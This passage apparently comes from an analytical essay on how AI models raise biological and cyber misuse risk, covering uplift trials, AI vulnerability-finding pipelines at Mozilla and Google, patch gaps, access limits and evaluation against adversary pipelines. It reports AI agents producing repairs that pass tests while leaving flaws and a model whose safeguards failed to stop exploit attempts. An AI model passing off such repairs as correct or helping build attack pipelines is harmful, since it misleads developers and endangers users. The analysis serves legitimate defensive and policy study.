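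AI helps novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The 95% interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so its lower end is about the same as the highest plausible figure for laboratory work. The studies used different people, models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is in the direction we would expect from the four conditions.

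The participants' behaviour offers some explanation. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and handle things. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. About 40% of the participants with AI access never gave a model a picture of their work.

### Why experts are a separate question

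A trial of novices using chatbots is weak evidence of what experts could do with a purpose-built system. An expert can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out a procedure that a beginner would get wrong. A pipeline could also run many designs through specialised software before anyone enters the laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case or the effect of adding scaffolding and tools.

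In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tests are no longer useful for assessing new models. Recent models improved mostly on the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter more for real risks.

Some differences suggest a lower risk outside the trial. The trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a person working in secret would have to find. Experts may gain less from a model than novices do, as in CSIS's ladder comparison.

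The most direct evidence on experts in 2026 comes from Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a skilled AI user. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imagined engineered disease. Three pairs included a plant disease specialist, and three included a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored every specialist pair, and the graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

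These teams resemble the builders of a pipeline much more than Hong and colleagues' undergraduates do. But with only six teams, the exercise could easily miss a moderate advantage for specialists. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, reported in September, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Neither exercise had a comparison group without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

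The June system card also covers trials of harmful plans. Non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift across most of the work, with the least uplift in acquiring materials and in production. Every plan had critical gaps. In chemistry, the model helped people with more expertise more. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expert, but could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and "materially increase their chances of success". The company called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so the evidence covers only plans on paper.

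Experts disagreed about whether the models were useful. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it zero. Three raters are too few to settle the question, and Anthropic has an interest in making its products look both capable and safe.

### What a pipeline could add

Anthropic expects better harnesses to reduce two of the faults its testers found: inventing citations and data, and losing track of constraints in long sessions. Ordinary software can help check for both. The company considered weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement more serious, and did not suggest that a harness would fix them.

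Mythos 5 did much better where people could score its work. On a harmless design problem whose organisers could grade every answer, it ranked with the strongest of 57 skilled people. On most measures it improved further when it received earlier attempts along with their scores. Biology therefore seems to resemble software, where a pipeline gets much more out of a model if it has a good way to check the model's work.

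Pipelines can also include specialised biological models, which are trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. RAND notes that such tools normally require expertise, and that agents may erode this barrier, though researchers have done little to measure it. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black likewise argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents make these models easier to operate. If so, a biologist who cannot program, or a programmer who knows little biology, could do more of the design work.

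By the earlier formula, a larger number of able designers makes it more likely that at least one of them wants to do harm. But far fewer of them could also make what they design.

### Which missing condition protects most?

The argument about misuse is strong for the design stage, where skilled people have already built working pipelines and one team has shown how easily such a pipeline could be redirected to cause harm. For the production of a weapon, the argument is still a conjecture. No published laboratory trial seems to have compared experts with and without AI, let alone experts with a purpose-built pipeline, and neither the trial of novices nor exercises on paper can fill that gap.

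For most would-be attackers, the main obstacle that biology presents and software does not is physical work. Physical work makes checking results slow and each failure expensive. It also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill that a model cannot supply, and it gives other people a chance to notice the attempt.

That protection is weakest against a state. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme already has laboratories and staff, so its main remaining obstacle is that testing designs is slow and uncertain. Better predictions would reduce that obstacle too. If half of a team's designs worked instead of one in twenty, the team would need a tenth as many experiments for each success.

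## Can defenders and access limits keep up?

Attacks on software have no physical stage to slow them down, so optimists about software security rely on two other protections. Defenders can run the same pipelines as attackers, sooner and with better knowledge of their own code, and the companies that develop the strongest models can choose who may use them. Both protections give defenders time, but that time helps only if people can fix flaws and install the fixes before similar models become available to everyone.

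### Defenders who searched first

Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's security team Project Zero, had found its first unknown flaw in real software by November 2024. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) reports that Google's investigators later had signs that attackers knew of an undisclosed flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep used their tip to find the flaw before anyone exploited it. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack. Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025) adds that the agent finds and reproduces flaws by itself, and people then verify them.

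Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the fullest account of a defensive pipeline. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* suggested that many of the 271 were minor, because the official advisory credited only three flaws to Claude.

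Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) answered that doubt in May. It rated the severity of 180 flaws as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, and explained that the advisory combines flaws found inside the company into a few entries. A high rating means normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. But Mozilla usually infers this from the type of crash and does not build an exploit. An attacker would generally have to combine several such flaws to take over a computer.

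The pipeline runs on top of Mozilla's fuzzing infrastructure. Each agent receives one file, is told that it contains a bug, and has to build a test case that proves the bug exists. Other stages remove duplicates, rank the findings and track the repairs. Mozilla's engineers found it easy to swap in a new model, and each better model improved every stage. They had also improved the pipeline between the two searches, so the jump from 22 to 271 does not settle AISLE's claim that the model matters less than the system.

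In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla says the pipeline found about 345 of them. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

### What can defenders do that attackers can't?

Access to source code gives defenders an advantage when the code is private, such as Cloudflare's, but anyone can read the source of Firefox and most of Chrome. Mozilla's advantages over attackers were early access to Mythos Preview, private reports of past flaws, and engineers who knew the code.

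Defenders can also check code before they release it, catching flaws before attackers can exploit them. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how AI tools scan proposed changes to Chrome. In May 2026 alone, the tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including a critical one.

Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because machines missed many flaws that a skilled person could find with months of work. If a model can find every kind of flaw that people can, that advantage shrinks. Because a program has a finite number of flaws, Mozilla concludes that defenders could eventually remove nearly all of them.

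A simple model shows how thorough they would have to be. Suppose a program has M flaws, defenders remove each with probability q, and an attacker finds each remaining one with probability s. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − (1 − q)s)^M

With 300 flaws and s = 10%, the attacker has a 78% chance of succeeding if defenders remove 95% of the flaws, and a 26% chance if they remove 99%. If an attack needs two different flaws, for example one to get into the browser and another to get out of its sandbox, and 150 of the flaws are of each kind, those chances fall to 28% and 2%.

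These figures assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use the same model in similar pipelines, attackers will tend to miss the same flaws that defenders miss, which favours the defenders. But different models find different flaws, so defenders would benefit from searching with several. Programmers also keep adding code, which introduces new flaws. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written software could become too complex for people to understand, and that flaws could then multiply faster than anyone finds them.

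### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Finding a flaw only helps defenders if they can repair it, and a repair is harder to check than a crash. A correct repair has to prevent every input from triggering the flaw while leaving the rest of the program's behaviour unchanged, and no test suite covers every case.

In the DARPA data, Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed repairs that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the minimal loop's 57 (46%) were wrong. Atlantis and Buttercup had lower error rates, 16% and 21%, but the comparison is rough because those rates come from the contest's scoring. The more accurate systems generally tested repairs against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program, or had a model criticise its own work.

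Some of the wrong repairs removed the symptom but not the cause. For example, agents often responded to an endless loop by just capping the number of iterations. Other repairs blocked only one route to the flaw, or changed what the program did. One repair to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another repair introduced a memory leak.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared repair systems on 19 Java flaws from the contest. Claude Code repaired 16, while the best purpose-built system repaired 13. This is encouraging for small projects, which could use a general agent instead of designing a pipeline, although Claude Code used far more tokens. But Xu and colleagues counted a repair as correct if it stopped the known crash and passed the project's tests. If Claude Code's 38% error rate applied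 here too, only about 10 of its 16 repairs would be right.

A wrong repair can leave users exposed while they believe they are safe, so somebody has to review every repair. Chrome's pipeline reduces that work by having one agent propose several repairs, another criticise them and others write tests, but a developer still reviews the result.

### Reports waiting for people

Google DeepMind (2025) predicted that people alone would find it increasingly difficult to keep up with AI-powered discovery. By March 2026, the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. A person had traditionally taken 5 to 30 minutes to assess each report, and sometimes longer. Google has since automated much of this work and estimates that the automation saves hundreds of hours a month.

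Small projects are in a worse position. If two volunteers each spend five hours a week on reports, and each report takes 30 minutes, they can handle 20 a week. If other people's pipelines send them 100 a week, the backlog grows by 80 a week and passes 1,300 in four months.

Requiring better evidence in bug reports helps defenders because it moves the work of checking back to the sender, but it also delays reports of real flaws that are hard to reproduce. Mozilla now asks outside researchers for a simple, reproducible test case before it pays a reward, and it reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find the same flaw.

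The backlog affects disclosure as well as repair. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the software company Chainguard reports that its system Athena had taken in more than 40,000 findings from over 500 open-source projects since June and produced more than 2,000 patches. Chainguard planned to begin with only about 50 disclosures, on 28 September. It argues that the bottleneck is responsible disclosure, not writing the fixes. But Chainguard sells secured software and gives no error rate for its patches, so its report does not show that repair has become easy.

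The first 50 were flaws that maintainers had already fixed in the newest version, sometimes years earlier, without announcing a vulnerability, so security scanners don't warn people who still run old versions. Maintainers reasonably tell these users to upgrade, but many users don't.

### A repair is also a hint

Like the operator of exploit_agent, any attacker can use a published fix as a hint about the flaw until users receive the fix. This period is called the patch gap. Changes to Chrome typically take weeks to reach most users, although Google sends out urgent security fixes sooner. Google is moving to weekly security updates and trying out two a week.

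A security fix for Chrome doesn't take effect until the user restarts the browser. Google says that assessing a flaw, then fixing it, testing the fix and releasing it can take one or two days, so much of the remaining risk may come from the delay before a restart. Google is developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it is running.

The speed of an attacker's pipeline matters even if it only exploits flaws that have already been patched. Suppose that each day 10% of the users who still need an update install it. An attacker who takes a week to turn the patch into an exploit will find 48% of users still exposed, compared with 90% for an attacker who takes a day.

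Defensive pipelines also give attackers more hints. Chrome's two latest major releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 combined. These fixes greatly help people who update quickly, but they give attackers more to use against those who don't. Mozilla reduces the risk by normally keeping detailed reports private for several months after a fix, although the changed code is public.

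### What can limits on access stop?

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that the company restricted the first release to "a limited group of critical industry partners". BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Identifies 271 Vulnerabilities in Mozilla’s Firefox* describes the programme, Project Glasswing, as a coordinated defence effort and says the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was reportedly seeking access.

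Keeping a model private stops most attackers from putting it into their pipelines, no matter how well they hide their purpose. It can't stop a dishonest employee of a partner, or someone who steals a partner's access. It also excludes most defenders, including many of the volunteers whose software large companies depend on.

OpenAI set looser limits on access to GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of approved testers can use the model's full abilities. This lets far more people use the model for ordinary work. It can also stop openly harmful requests, and OpenAI can close accounts it catches misusing the model. But a safeguard that checks requests one at a time may miss the purpose of a pipeline that combines many of them.

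Neither arrangement restricts anyone who has an equally good model on a private machine, so the value of both depends on how far behind open-weight models are.

### Four to seven months

AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on a July 2026 comparison of two leading Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the simulated network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

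AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated their abilities. It also found them much cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, at advertised prices. A pipeline could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which helps with any step that DeepSeek can sometimes do.

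Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, soon did better. The British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it within days of its release in July. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

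Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It gained full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The lag is therefore longer for exploit writing, the step where a pipeline was least able to replace a strong model.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. Safeguards on company-hosted models are "modestly effective", but attackers keep finding ways around them. Sophisticated users can also turn to open models, which have no enforceable limits and are already good enough for many purposes. He concludes that governments should concentrate on the effects of misuse.

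His conclusion follows if the goal is prevention, but restricted access can still delay some of the most difficult work, as Kimi K3's failures at exploits show. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A defender with early access to a closed model has roughly four to seven months to find a flaw, fix it and get people to install the fix before an open model of similar ability arrives. Mozilla and Google can do that for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital with old equipment may still be unpatched years later.

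Rescorla also thinks attackers currently have the advantage, which seems to contradict Mozilla's optimism. Both may be right, since he is describing software in general and Mozilla is describing a well-staffed project that had early access to the best model.

### Testing a model in an adversary's pipeline

If companies use tests to decide who may have a model, the tests have to measure what a skilled attacker could do with it. For one harmful task, the relevant figure is

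the highest value of P(success | model, pipeline) over all pipelines that a capable adversary could build and afford

Testing a model in any single scaffold gives only a lower bound on what it can do. In the earlier five-stage theft, the model succeeded 8% of the time without help and 72% of the time in a pipeline. A developer who would withhold any model scoring above 20% would release this one if they tested it only without a pipeline.

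Testers can't try every pipeline, but they can do much better than running the model in a plain loop. They can switch off the safeguards, give skilled engineers time to build for the model, include the best public designs, and report how success rises with the budget. Mozilla's experience suggests this need not be slow, because testers could keep a set of strong pipelines and swap each new model into them, though they would have to repeat the tests as pipelines improve. Open-weight models also need a wide margin of safety before release, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

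The developers' 2025 frameworks accepted this principle to different degrees. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was the most explicit. It called for tests that approximated everything an adversary could get from a model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refused. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to considering what realistic attackers could gain from scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, testers tried to give models suitable scaffolding. All three frameworks let each company judge when a scaffold was good enough. The companies revise these documents often, so the versions in force in late 2026 may differ.

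### Which defences would survive a better model?

Defences differ in what an attacker has to change to get around them.

| What the defence depends on | Examples | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | restricted access, refusals, monitoring of accounts, tests before release | an open-weight model of similar ability |
| The pipeline | defenders' own searches, detection of an attack tool's recognisable traces | a pipeline that finds different flaws or leaves different traces |
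| Neither | layered protections, safer programming languages, fast automatic updates | slow adoption, and new ways around the protection |

Layered protections don't depend on knowing how an attacker found a flaw, and Mozilla has direct evidence that they work against AI. Outside researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with templates that the browser's privileged code relies on. In response, Mozilla's engineers locked those templates by default. They later read the records of their AI pipeline, which had found hundreds of other flaws, and saw that the change had blocked its many attempts at the same kind of escape.

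Safer programming languages take years to spread through old software. Mozilla and Google are both moving towards Rust, which prevents many memory errors, but Mozilla can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code. Most of Chrome is still in C++ too, and Google expects diminishing returns within a few years from adding protections to that code.
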